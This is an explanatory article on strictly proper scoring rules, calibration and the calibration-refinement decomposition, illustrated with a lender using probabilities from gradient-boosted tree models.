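# Proper scoring rules and calibrated probabilities from tree-based models

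## Probability forecasts, calibration and tree models

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an uncertain event, such as rain tomorrow or a borrower's failure to repay. A scoring rule grades the forecast once the outcome is known. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected grade only by reporting the probability they believe. Meteorologists adopted such rules in the mid-twentieth century to check weather forecasts, and machine learning engineers now use the same formulas to train models. These include gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each fitted to reduce the loss left by the earlier ones. They are a standard choice for tabular data. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, gradient boosting accounted for 32 per cent of all reported uses of AI,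 against 10 per cent for the next most common type of model.

### A lender's decision

Credit makes a convenient running case, because a lender acts on the probability itself. Suppose that a repaid loan earns 1,000 pounds and a default costs 9,000. If p is an applicant's probability of default, the expected profit from lending is

(1 − p) × 1,000 − p × 9,000 = 1,000 − 10,000p

which is positive only when p is below 0.10. An applicant with a default probability of 0.02 brings an expected profit of 800 pounds, and one with a probability of 0.20 brings an expected loss of 1,000. Both are more likely to repay than not, so a classifier that outputs only the likelier outcome gives them the same label.

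The threshold of 0.10 follows from a general rule. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), gives the threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of one false alarm and one miss. For the lender, a false alarm is refusing someone who would have repaid (1,000 pounds of lost profit), and a miss is making a loan that goes bad (a loss of 9,000 pounds). If the loss on a bad loan fell to 4,000 pounds, the threshold would rise to 0.20 and the lender could keep the same model. The rule assumes that a stated probability of 0.10 corresponds to a one-in-ten risk.

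*CredWise* (2026) describes a credit-scoring system built on boosted trees, which corrects the model's probability and then classes an applicant as a predicted default if the result is 0.23 or above. If that threshold were based on costs alone, it would imply that a missed default costs about 3.3 times as much as a wrongly refused loan. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) gives two reasons why the share of correct predictions is a poor guide here: most borrowers repay, and a missed default costs far more than a false alarm. If 10 per cent of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right 90 per cent of the time but identifies no defaults. The notes to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), a public data set of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, describe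 an estimated default probability as more valuable for risk management than a label of credible or not credible.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases given probability p, a fraction p turn out positive. In symbols, let Y = 1 stand for a default and p(X) for the probability that a model assigns to an applicant with features X. The model is calibrated if

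P(Y = 1 | p(X) = s) = s

for every value s that it outputs. This is a statement about groups. If a borrower with a forecast of 0.05 defaults, the forecast was not thereby wrong, and only a long run of borrowers with similar forecasts can show whether 0.05 was the right number.

The idea of calibration is older than machine learning. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which the forecaster Cleve Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. It rained after 6 of the 18 forecasts between 30 and 39 per cent, or 33 per cent of the time, which is about right. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 per cent, or 53 per cent of the time, so those forecasts were somewhat low.

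A reliability diagram plots such a table, with the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. If the forecaster is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. A point above the diagonal means that the event happened more often in that group than the forecasts implied. Most models output a different number for nearly every case, so the analyst must first sort the forecasts into bins, and the choice of bins affects the diagram. When Silva Filho and colleagues redrew Hallenbeck's data with only two bins, most of the pattern disappeared. Very narrow bins, on the other hand, hold too few cases to give reliable frequencies. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) criticises the ad hoc choice of bins and proposes computing them from the data, with the constraint that the recalibrated probability never falls as the forecast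 rises.

The Basel Framework, the bank capital standard that BIS (the Bank for International Settlements) publishes, requires a similar comparison. Banks with their own risk models must compare realised default rates with estimated probabilities for each grade of borrower, and update the analysis at least once a year. The division into grades is important because the overall averages can match even when the probabilities for individual grades are wrong. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) tests a boosted model on ten splits of a data set on home-equity credit lines. The model's mean predicted probability ranged from 0.484 to 0.528, close to the observed default rate of 0.478 to 0.512, but within tenths of the test sample the average gap between prediction and outcome was 0.021 to 0.047. Some of that gap will be noise, since each tenth holds few borrowers.

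### Log loss and the Brier score

Calibration describes a set of forecasts. To train or compare models, one also needs a grade for each single forecast. Let p be the forecast and let y be 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. The two most common grades, both strictly proper and both better when lower, are

log loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. If a model forecasts a 0.10 probability of default and the borrower defaults, the log loss is −ln 0.10 = 2.303 and the Brier score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. If the borrower repays, the scores are 0.105 and 0.01. A model's score on a data set is the average over its cases. The two rules differ most for forecasts near 0 or 1. The Brier score never exceeds 1, while log loss has no upper limit and is infinite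 when an event with a forecast probability of 0 occurs.

The Brier score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason for "hedging" or "playing the system". His version adds the squared differences between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so it is twice the modern score. The numbers below use the modern scale.

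### The base-rate forecaster

A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best by always forecasting the base rate, which is the overall frequency of the event. In Brier's example it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, so the best constant forecast is 0.3, which scores 0.21. The actual forecasts, which varied from occasion to occasion, scored about 0.095.

The constant forecast is nevertheless perfectly calibrated, because it puts every occasion into one group and it rained on 30 per cent of those occasions. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) uses this forecaster as its example of a perfectly calibrated but useless classifier, and the lender's profits support that judgement. Suppose that 100 of the lender's 1,000 applicants will default. Of the 500 who have missed a payment in the past year, 90 will default, compared with only 10 of the other 500. The table compares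 three forecasters, using the profits and losses assumed earlier.

| Forecaster | Forecast, no missed payment | Forecast, missed payment | Calibrated? | Brier score | Log loss | Profit (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.0900 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Two groups | 0.02 | 0.18 | Yes | 0.0836 | 0.285 | 400,000 |
| Two groups, risks halved | 0.01 | 0.09 | No | 0.0877 | 0.306 | 0 |

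If the lender uses only the base rate, every applicant is exactly at the threshold, and the lender makes no profit whether it accepts all of them or none. With the second forecaster, the lender accepts only the 500 safer applicants, of whom 490 repay and 10 default, and makes a profit of 400,000 pounds. The third forecaster ranks the applicants just as well as the second, but both its forecasts are below 0.10, so the lender accepts everybody and makes no profit. Both scores place the third forecaster between the other two.

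A lender deciding how much to set aside against 1,000 loans needs little more than the base rate. To choose among applicants, though, it needs forecasts that differ between good and bad risks as well as match the observed frequencies. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes a tension between these aims, since more informative forecasts are harder to calibrate.

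### Decision trees and ensembles

Fitting a decision tree to data finds groups like the two in the table. Each split in the tree compares one feature of a case with a threshold (for instance, whether the latest repayment was at least two months late) and sends the case down one of two branches. Each branch leads to another split or to a leaf, and every case that reaches the same leaf gets the same prediction. For probabilities, the natural prediction is the fraction of positives among the training cases in the leaf, so a leaf with 200 past borrowers, 30 of whom defaulted, predicts 0.15. The second forecaster in the table is a tree with one split and two leaves, and the base-rate forecaster is a tree with no splits.

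The program that grows a tree usually works greedily. It tries the available features and thresholds, keeps the split that most reduces a measure of error on the training data, and then repeats the search inside each of the two parts. The split on missed payments, for example, lowers the Brier score from 0.0900 to 0.0836.

A single tree gives coarse probabilities because it can output only as many different values as it has leaves. Ensembles combine many trees: a random forest averages trees grown separately on random variations of the data, while boosting builds its trees in sequence. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default*, random forests and two forms of gradient boosting consistently outperformed both single trees and logistic regression, the traditional method in credit scoring.

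Boosted trees no longer perform best on all tabular data. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared them with neural networks and a foundation model for tables (a network pretrained on millions of synthetic data sets) on 3,030 data sets and found that no method was consistently best. *Beyond IID* (2026), which used 142 data sets, found that such foundation models matched or beat the older methods on data sets of up to 100,000 rows. Trees and conventional neural networks stayed ahead on larger data sets, and on tasks where the test cases come from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital.

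### Log-odds and the sigmoid

Boosting adds up the outputs of its trees, and a sum of arbitrary numbers can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The usual remedy is to do the adding on another scale. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

F = ln(p/(1 − p))

As p goes from 0 to 1, F goes from minus infinity to plus infinity, and it passes through 0 at p = 0.5. The sigmoid is the inverse function, which turns any number back into a probability:

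p = 1/(1 + e^(−F))

The raw score of a case x is the sum F(x) that the ensemble produces for it, and the link is the function that connects raw scores and probabilities.

Suppose the ensemble starts every applicant at the base rate of 0.10, which is a raw score of −2.197 in log-odds. For one applicant, three trees add 0.8, −0.2 and 0.3, which raises the raw score to −1.297 and the probability to 0.215. The same total of 0.9 would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.711, so the same change in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. The sigmoid keeps the result between 0 and 1, but the share of such applicants who default may still differ from 21.5 per cent.

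### Training data and test data

Analysts can settle that only with cases that were not used to fit the model. With enough splits, a tree can usually put each past borrower in a separate leaf. Its predictions for those borrowers are then all 0 or 1 and all correct, both scores are zero, and a reliability diagram drawn from the same data looks perfect. For new applicants, some predictions of 0 or 1 will be wrong, and a single wrong one makes the average log loss infinite. Analysts therefore fit a model on training data and judge it on separate test data. They often use a third portion, the validation data, for choices such as when to stop adding trees. *CredWise* uses data from 2007 to 2016 for training, 2017 for validation and 2018 for testing.

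The split between training and test data should follow the order of the years. *Beyond IID* follows the principle that test data should reflect the unseen data a model will face in use, which for a lender means later applicants. A random split would put loans from the same years in both sets and could make the model look better than it will prove in use. The BIS's Basel rules similarly require that estimation techniques perform well in out-of-sample tests and that the borrowers behind the estimates be comparable with the bank's current ones. Calibration depends on the population as well as the model, so a model calibrated for borrowers in a boom may be badly miscalibrated in a recession.

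Gradient boosting can train directly on log loss, whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. Even so, *CredWise* corrected its model's output before using it in a lending decision. Can a lender use probabilities from trees trained on such a score without checking or correcting them?

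## Why strictly proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities

A program that trains a model on log loss looks for forecasts that make the average loss small, so the lender needs to know which forecasts those are. Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p. Let S(p, 1) be the score if the event happens and S(p, 0) the score if it does not, with lower scores better. The forecaster's expected score is

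E(p; q) = q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0)

The rule S is proper if, for every q, no report has a lower expected score than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected score. A rule that gave all forecasts a score of zero would be proper but useless, because a dishonest forecast would score as well as an honest one. Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a number that depends only on the outcome, leaves the best report unchanged. Brier's original score and the modern one, which is half as large, therefore give the same incentive.

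The statistician I. J. Good proposed log loss in 1952 and, according to *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006), suggested that the UK Met Office's funding should vary with it. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956.

The algebra is the same whether q is the forecaster's belief or the true probability. Bröcker and Smith point out that the case for propriety does not require a true probability to exist. Under an improper rule, a forecaster who believes q can calculate that some other forecast will probably score better, even if q is right. They consider such a rule internally inconsistent, whether or not anyone is tempted to lie.

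### The optimum for log loss and the Brier score

For log loss, the expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to the report is

(p − q) / (p(1 − p))

which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected loss therefore falls until the report reaches q and rises from there. An honest forecaster expects a loss of −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is the Shannon entropy of the event. Any other report adds

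q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise.

The Brier score needs only some rearranging:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right does not contain p, so the forecaster can change only the second term, the squared distance between report and belief. This term is zero when the forecaster reports what they believe.

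Swapping the believed and reported probabilities can change the excess in expected log loss, but not the excess in expected Brier score. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 adds 0.154 to the expected log loss, while one who believes 0.9 and reports 0.7 adds 0.116. Both add 0.04 to the expected Brier score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) cites a 1971 result by the statistician Leonard Savage, which implies that for two outcomes the squared distance is the only symmetric excess, up to a constant multiple.

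### A forecaster who believes 0.7

The table gives the expected scores of a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7. It includes absolute error, |y − p|, which may seem the most natural measure.

| Report | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

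Expected log loss and expected Brier score are both lowest when the forecaster reports the probability they believe. If they believe an event has probability 0.7 and report p, their expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. This falls as p rises, so their best report is 1. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the general result that under absolute error the best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. If the lender paid its analysts by absolute error, they would do best to forecast zero risk for every applicant more likely to repay than not, and the lender would approve all of those loans.

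Absolute error rewards exaggerated forecasts because it changes at the same rate across the whole scale. Raising the reported probability p by 0.01 lowers the error by 0.01 if the event happens and raises it by 0.01 if it does not. A forecaster who thinks the event more likely than not can therefore keep lowering their expected error by raising p until it reaches 1. Under the Brier score, raising p by a small amount d lowers the score by about 2(1 − p)d if the event happens and raises it by about 2pd if it does not, so the possible improvement shrinks and the possible penalty grows as p rises. If the forecaster believes the event has probability q, the expected improvement and penalty are equal when q(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, that is, when p = q.

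Bröcker and Smith find the same fault in what they call the naive linear score, which is the negative of the probability (or probability density) that the forecast gave to the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, this equals the absolute error minus 1. They correct the fault by doubling the score and adding the sum of the squared probabilities, or the integral of the squared density for continuous outcomes. With two outcomes, the corrected score is twice the Brier score minus 1.

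Absolute error can even favour forecasts that contradict each other. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, considers a ball drawn at random from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. A forecaster who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3. One who gives each colour a probability of 0 has a total error of only 1, whichever ball is drawn, even though these forecasts together imply that no ball will be drawn. Under the Brier score, where lower is also better, the totals are 0.67 and 1, so the forecasts of 1/3 score better. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove a general theorem that connects the coherence of a set of forecasts (their agreement with the laws of probability) with whether another set can beat it under a proper rule whatever happens. For example,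 someone who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain has a total Brier score of 0.52 whether or not it rains, but would have scored 0.50 by giving 0.5 to each.

A proper score can also become improper when an analyst adjusts it. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average score to that of a reference forecast, such as the base rate. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper. For a single loan with a reference forecast of 0.10, the reference scores 0.81 if the borrower defaults and 0.01 if the borrower repays, so dividing by it gives the forecaster's squared error 81 times more weight if the borrower repays. An analyst who believes the risk is 0.30 then gets the best expected skill score by reporting about 0.005. The benefit of such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts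 grows, because the reference forecast's average score becomes nearly constant.

### Concave curves and their tangents

Log loss and the Brier score belong to an infinite family of proper rules that all come from the same construction. For a fixed report p, the expected score E(p; q) is a straight line in q, running from S(p, 0) at q = 0 to S(p, 1) at q = 1. Let H(q) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes q and reports it. If the rule is proper, no line passes below H, and the line for report p touches H at q = p. H is therefore the lower edge of the lines for all possible reports, and the lower edge of a set of straight lines is always concave.

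The construction also works in reverse. Draw any smooth concave curve H between 0 and 1, take its tangent at p, and read off the tangent's height at the two ends:

S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p) H′(p)

S(p, 0) = H(p) − p H′(p)

A tangent to a concave curve never passes below it, so the resulting rule is proper. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point, so the rule is strictly proper.

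For the Brier score, H(q) = q(1 − q). At q = 0.7, this curve has a height of 0.21 and a slope of −0.4. The tangent at that point equals 0.49 at q = 0 and 0.09 at q = 1. These are the Brier scores of a 0.7 forecast when the event does not occur and when it does. At any other q, the vertical gap between the tangent and the curve is the excess loss of someone who believes q but reports 0.7. Applying the same steps to the entropy curve gives log loss.

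Absolute error fails this test. An honest forecaster expects an absolute error of 2q(1 − q), which is also a concave curve, but the lines for the reports are not its tangents. At 0.7 the curve's slope is −0.8 and the slope of the line for a report of 0.7 is −0.4, so the line crosses the curve. Someone who believes 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 from reporting 0.6 and 0.46 from reporting 0.7.

The share of wrong predictions is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one, as Gneiting and Raftery note. If a forecast counts as wrong whenever the outcome it made less likely occurs, H(q) is the smaller of q and 1 − q, and its graph is two straight pieces that meet at 0.5. All reports above 0.5 share the same line, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects the same score from reporting 0.51 or 0.99 as from reporting 0.7.

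McCarthy and Savage established this characterisation for events with a finite number of outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery extended it to probability distributions in general. They treat scores as rewards, so their curves are convex. Their theorem requires expected scores to be finite, except that a forecast may have an infinitely bad expected score if it differs from the forecaster's belief. This exception is necessary for the theorem to cover log loss.

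### Costs averaged over decision thresholds

The concave curve explains why a rule is proper but gives little help in choosing among proper rules. In 1989, the statistician Mark Schervish published a theorem that connects this choice to decisions like the lender's.

Levinstein explains it with a decision about whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, Alice loses 1 unit of utility with her umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with it, because it is a nuisance to carry, and nothing without it. The wrong decision therefore loses her 3 more units than the right one in rain and 2 more in dry weather, so she should take the umbrella if her probability of rain is above 2/5. Dividing these two extra losses by their sum gives 3/5 and 2/5. For any decision with threshold t, the same scaling gives a loss of 1 − t for a miss and t for a false alarm. The lender's costs at a threshold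 of 0.10 become 0.9 and 0.1, in units of 10,000 pounds.

The cost of acting on a forecast at one threshold is itself a proper scoring rule, though not a strictly proper one, since only the side of the threshold matters. A forecaster who does not know which decisions will depend on the forecast can take an average over thresholds, with a weight w(t) that reflects how likely each threshold is and how much is at stake there:

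S(p, 1) = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, for t from p to 1

S(p, 0) = ∫ t w(t) dt, for t from 0 to p

If the event happens, the forecast p leads to a mistake at every threshold above p, and the first integral adds up the losses from those mistakes. If the event does not happen, the mistakes are at the thresholds below p. By Schervish's theorem, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has this form under mild conditions. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has positive weight.

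A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − p)² and p², the Brier score. A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) gives −ln p and −ln(1 − p), the log loss. Both scores are therefore average losses from decisions, and they differ only in how they weight those decisions.

On this reading, a wrong probability does damage when it falls on the other side of the lender's threshold from the true risk. The forecaster in the first section who halved all the risks gave 0.09 to applicants whose true risk was 0.18. The lender's threshold of 0.10 lies between the two numbers, so the lender made loans with an expected loss of 800 pounds each, and 500 such loans account for the missing 400,000 pounds. Halving the other group's risk from 0.02 to 0.01 did no harm, because both numbers are below the threshold. A lender with a threshold of 0.015 would have been harmed only by this second error. Both errors worsen the expected value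 of a strictly proper score, whichever threshold the lender uses.

### Log loss compared with the Brier score

Log loss gives a weight of 4 to a threshold of 0.5, about 11 to 0.10 and about 101 to 0.01, whereas the Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. Log loss is therefore much more sensitive to errors in small probabilities. Suppose that a loan has a default risk of 0.001 and a model predicts 0.0001. An insurer who based premiums on that prediction would charge a tenth of the right amount. The error raises the expected log loss by about 18 per cent above its minimum, but raises the expected Brier score by less than 0.1 per cent.

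Levinstein recommends the Brier score for someone who expects thresholds to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and something close to log loss when the important decisions lie near the ends. Differences between small probabilities can matter there: a homeowner who puts the risk of a fire at 0.01 will pay far more for insurance than one who puts it at 0.0001. But log loss also separates a risk of one in a million from one in ten million, and hardly any decision depends on that difference. For the lender with a threshold near 0.10, log loss puts more weight on probabilities near the threshold, relative to the middle of the scale, than the Brier score does, but it puts still more on risks so small that the lender would approve the loan anyway.

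The total weight behind log loss is infinite, and so is the penalty when an event with a forecast probability of 0 occurs. One argument for this penalty is that someone who acted on a probability of 0 would have bet against the event at any odds. But log loss can't compare two models that both make such an error, and Bröcker and Smith accept that evaluators who must grade such forecasts need another score.

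Every strictly proper scoring rule gives an exactly correct forecast the best expected score, but different rules can rank two wrong forecasts differently. If the true probability is 0.7, a model that predicts 0.88 has a lower expected Brier score than one that predicts 0.50 (0.242 against 0.250) but a higher expected log loss (0.726 against 0.693). Lower is better for both scores, so each ranks a different model first. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that such disagreements are unavoidable and persist even with unlimited data. Since all real models are somewhat wrong, an evaluator who picks a score also decides which errors are tolerable.

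With three or more outcomes, the Brier score also depends on how a model divides probability among the outcomes that did not occur, whereas log loss depends only on the probability of the outcome that did. Suppose a borrower can repay on time, repay late or default, and two models both give 0.6 to repayment on time. The first gives 0.2 to each of the other outcomes, and the second gives 0.4 to late repayment and 0 to default. If the borrower repays on time, both models have a log loss of 0.511, but the Brier score, summed over the three outcomes, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.32 for the second.

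A scoring rule is local if the score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. With three or more outcomes, log loss is the only smooth, strictly proper local rule, apart from changes of scale and added constants. To see why, let s(q) be the score when the actual outcome was given probability q. For honesty to be optimal, small shifts of probability from one outcome to another must bring no gain, so q s′(q) must be the same for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, this must hold for so many combinations of probabilities that q s′(q) has to be constant, which makes s a multiple of −ln q plus a constant. With two outcomes, the condition only compares q with 1 − q, and many rules satisfy it, including the Brier score.

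Researchers disagree about whether locality is desirable. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count in judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give credit for near misses. Such credit matters most for continuous outcomes such as temperature.

### When the incentive fails

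All of this assumes that the forecaster wants the lowest expected score. People paid for their forecasts may want something else. Suppose that an analyst's pay in pounds is 100 × (1 − Brier score) and that the analyst believes the probability of an event is 0.7. An honest report pays 91 pounds if the event happens and 51 if it does not, for an average of 79. A report of 0.65 pays 87.75 or 57.75, for an average of 78.75. A cautious analyst may well accept 25 pence less on average to narrow the gap between the two payments from 40 pounds to 30. If the analyst values money by its square root, a common model of risk aversion, the best report is about 0.65. The employer can remove this motive by using the score to set the analyst's chance of winning a fixed prize. An analyst who maximises expected utility then wants the highest expected chance of winning, which an honest report provides.

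Contests in which only the winner gets a prize push forecasters away from honest probabilities. Suppose eleven people forecast a single event to which they all give a probability of 0.7, and the prize goes to the lowest score and is shared in a tie. If everybody is honest, each expects one eleventh of the prize. Someone who reports 0.71 instead has a 70 per cent chance of winning all of it, because both log loss and the Brier score give a better score to the higher report when the event happens. Going slightly higher works in the same way from any shared report below 1. If the other ten all report 1, the best reply is to go lower and win the whole prize with probability 0.3. Whatever report the group shares, each person can therefore gain by changing their own. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic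 score. On any such platform, the incentive also depends on how the organisers turn scores into prizes or rankings.

A forecaster may also care about what other people do with the forecast. Suppose the analyst receives the same bonus plus a commission of 50 pounds for each loan approved. For an applicant with a risk of 0.18, reporting just under 0.10 secures the approval and lowers the expected bonus by 100 × 0.08², or 64 pence. The bonus would have to be about 78 times larger to outweigh the commission. The expected score changes little near the honest report, so a strictly proper rule alone is a weak defence against outside interests.

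Levinstein explicitly states two related assumptions: the probability of the event must not depend on the forecaster's belief, and the forecaster must not value particular beliefs for their own sake. Lending can violate the first assumption. If a lender charges more interest because the estimated risk is high, and the higher payments cause some borrowers to default, the forecast has changed the probability it was meant to describe.

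### Rewarding calibration directly

Lenders want calibrated forecasts, but the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that rewarding forecasters for calibration itself would be improper over any short run.

A dishonest forecast can lower a weather forecaster's expected penalty if the penalty is the squared gap between each forecast and the observed frequency of rain on days with that forecast, averaged over all days. Suppose the forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance of rain on each of the first nine days of a ten-day period, and it rained on two of them. On the tenth morning the sky is black and the forecaster is 90 per cent sure of rain. Reporting 90 per cent puts that day in a group of its own and leaves the 30 per cent group with 2 wet days out of 9, for an expected penalty of 0.0144. If the forecaster reports 30 per cent again and it rains, that group has 3 wet days out of 10 and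 the penalty is zero. Allowing for the 10 per cent chance of a dry day, the expected penalty for reporting 30 per cent is only 0.001.

A forecaster who must commit to all ten forecasts in advance also has an incentive to misreport. Suppose that five of the days have a 0.9 chance of rain and five have a 0.1 chance, independently of each other. Honest forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.018, because the frequency of rain in a group of five days varies by luck. Forecasting 0.5 every day discards what the forecaster knows about individual days, but it lowers the expected penalty to 0.009, because all ten days form one larger group with a true average of 0.5.

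Dawid proves in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster who updates beliefs by the rules of probability expects to be well calibrated, and so sees no long-run gain in lying. However, the forecaster who says 0.5 every day will also be calibrated in the end, so a reward for long-run calibration alone cannot favour more informative forecasts. Proper scores discourage lying and also reward informative forecasts, because calibration is only one part of what they measure.

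### Honest reports and accurate ones

An honest forecaster can still be wrong. *Proper Scoring Rules* distinguishes honesty from accuracy using two forecasters, Alice and Babur, who predict the same long series of independent events. Suppose each event has a probability of 0.7, Alice believes this, and Babur believes 0.5. If both report what they believe, Alice's average Brier score will approach 0.21 and Babur's will be 0.25. A proper rule ranks Babur below Alice but gives him no reason to report anything other than 0.5, since that is what he believes.

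The objections about human motives, such as hidden beliefs, risk aversion and commissions, do not apply to a tree-growing program, which minimises the average score on its training data. In the leaf described earlier, 30 of 200 past borrowers defaulted. If every borrower in that leaf gets the same forecast p, the average score is E(p; 0.15), the expected score of someone who believes the probability of default is 0.15 and forecasts p. Minimising log loss or the Brier score therefore gives a forecast of 0.15, while minimising absolute error gives 0.

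Waghmare and Ziegel state the corresponding theorem for forecasts that depend on features. If a forecaster could choose any function of the features and average the loss over the whole population, a strictly proper loss would be lowest only when the forecast equals the true conditional probability for essentially every case. A lender has a limited sample and a limited set of trees, so the forecast that minimises the loss under those limits may differ from the true probability.

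## How a proper score splits into calibration and refinement

If applicants with a forecast of 0.09 default at a rate of 0.18, a lender can correct the error by replacing every 0.09 with 0.18. But this cannot distinguish safe applicants from risky ones if the model gives them the same forecast. A model's average score reflects both faults, and a short calculation separates them.

### Sorting the cases by forecast

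Put all cases with the same forecast p into one group, and let c be the fraction of that group that turns out positive. The group's average score is then E(p; c), the expected score of someone who believes c and reports p. For the Brier score this equals (p − c)² + c(1 − c), so averaging over all cases gives

expected Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of c(1 − c)

The first average is the calibration error, which is zero only if every group's forecast matches its frequency. The second is the refinement error, which depends on how the model sorts cases into groups but not on the forecast it gives each group. It is zero only if each group contains only positives or only negatives.

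The same steps work for any strictly proper score. If H(c) is again the expected score of an honest report and d(p, c) is the excess from reporting p instead, then

expected loss = average of d(p, c) + average of H(c)

For log loss, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is the entropy. DeGroot and Fienberg derived a split of this kind for yes-or-no events in 1982. Bröcker extended it to any finite number of outcomes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008).

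Suppose a model forecasts 0.9 for half of all cases, and 70 per cent of those turn out positive. It forecasts 0.2 for the other half, and 20 per cent of those turn out positive.

| | Cases given 0.9 | Cases given 0.2 | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction positive | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Calibration error | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Refinement error | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.185 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.205 |

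Calibration error makes up about 10 per cent of the forecasts' Brier score. Their log loss is 0.632, of which 0.077, or 12 per cent, is calibration error.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a three-term version in 1973. He wrote the refinement error of the Brier score as uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast, and resolution is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the base rate. In the example, uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 and resolution is 0.25² = 0.0625, so the refinement error is 0.185. Uncertainty depends on the data, not the model, which makes Brier scores from different data sets hard to compare. A score of 0.09 would be excellent in this example, but for the lender with a 10 per cent default rate, the base-rate forecast already scores 0.09.

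Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* replaces Murphy's long derivation with a comparison of three sets of forecasts scored on the same outcomes: the model's own (0.205), the same forecasts with each number replaced by its group's frequency (0.185), and the constant base rate (0.2475). Calibration error is the model's score minus the group-frequency score, and resolution is the base-rate score minus the group-frequency score.

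### The best possible relabelling

A relabelling is a rule that replaces each forecast with another number, always the same number for the same forecast. Write f for the model and g for the relabelling. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove that for any proper loss

refinement error of f = lowest expected loss of g(f(X)) over all relabellings g

and that the calibration error is the amount by which the model's own loss exceeds this minimum. The proof rests on propriety. A relabelling must give everyone in a group the same new number, and the number with the lowest expected loss is the group's frequency c. In the example, the best relabelling turns 0.9 into 0.7 and leaves 0.2 alone, which lowers the Brier score from 0.205 to 0.185. To go lower, the model would have to separate cases that now share a forecast.

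The relabelling does not have to preserve the order of the forecasts. Suppose a model gave 0.1 to the half of cases with 70 per cent positives and 0.8 to the half with 20 per cent. Its Brier score would be very poor, at 0.545, but its refinement error would still be 0.185 because it sorts the cases into the same two groups.

A lower total loss therefore need not mean better calibration. The lender's base-rate forecaster had a Brier score of 0.0900, all of it refinement error. The forecaster who separated the two groups of applicants but forecast half of each group's true risk was worse calibrated, yet had a lower score of 0.0877, of which 0.0041 was calibration error and 0.0836 refinement error. Relabelling could correct this forecaster's risks, but it could not improve the base-rate forecast, which had no calibration error. Berta and colleagues find that the two errors often reach their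 lowest values at different stages of training, so a lower loss during training need not mean better calibration either.

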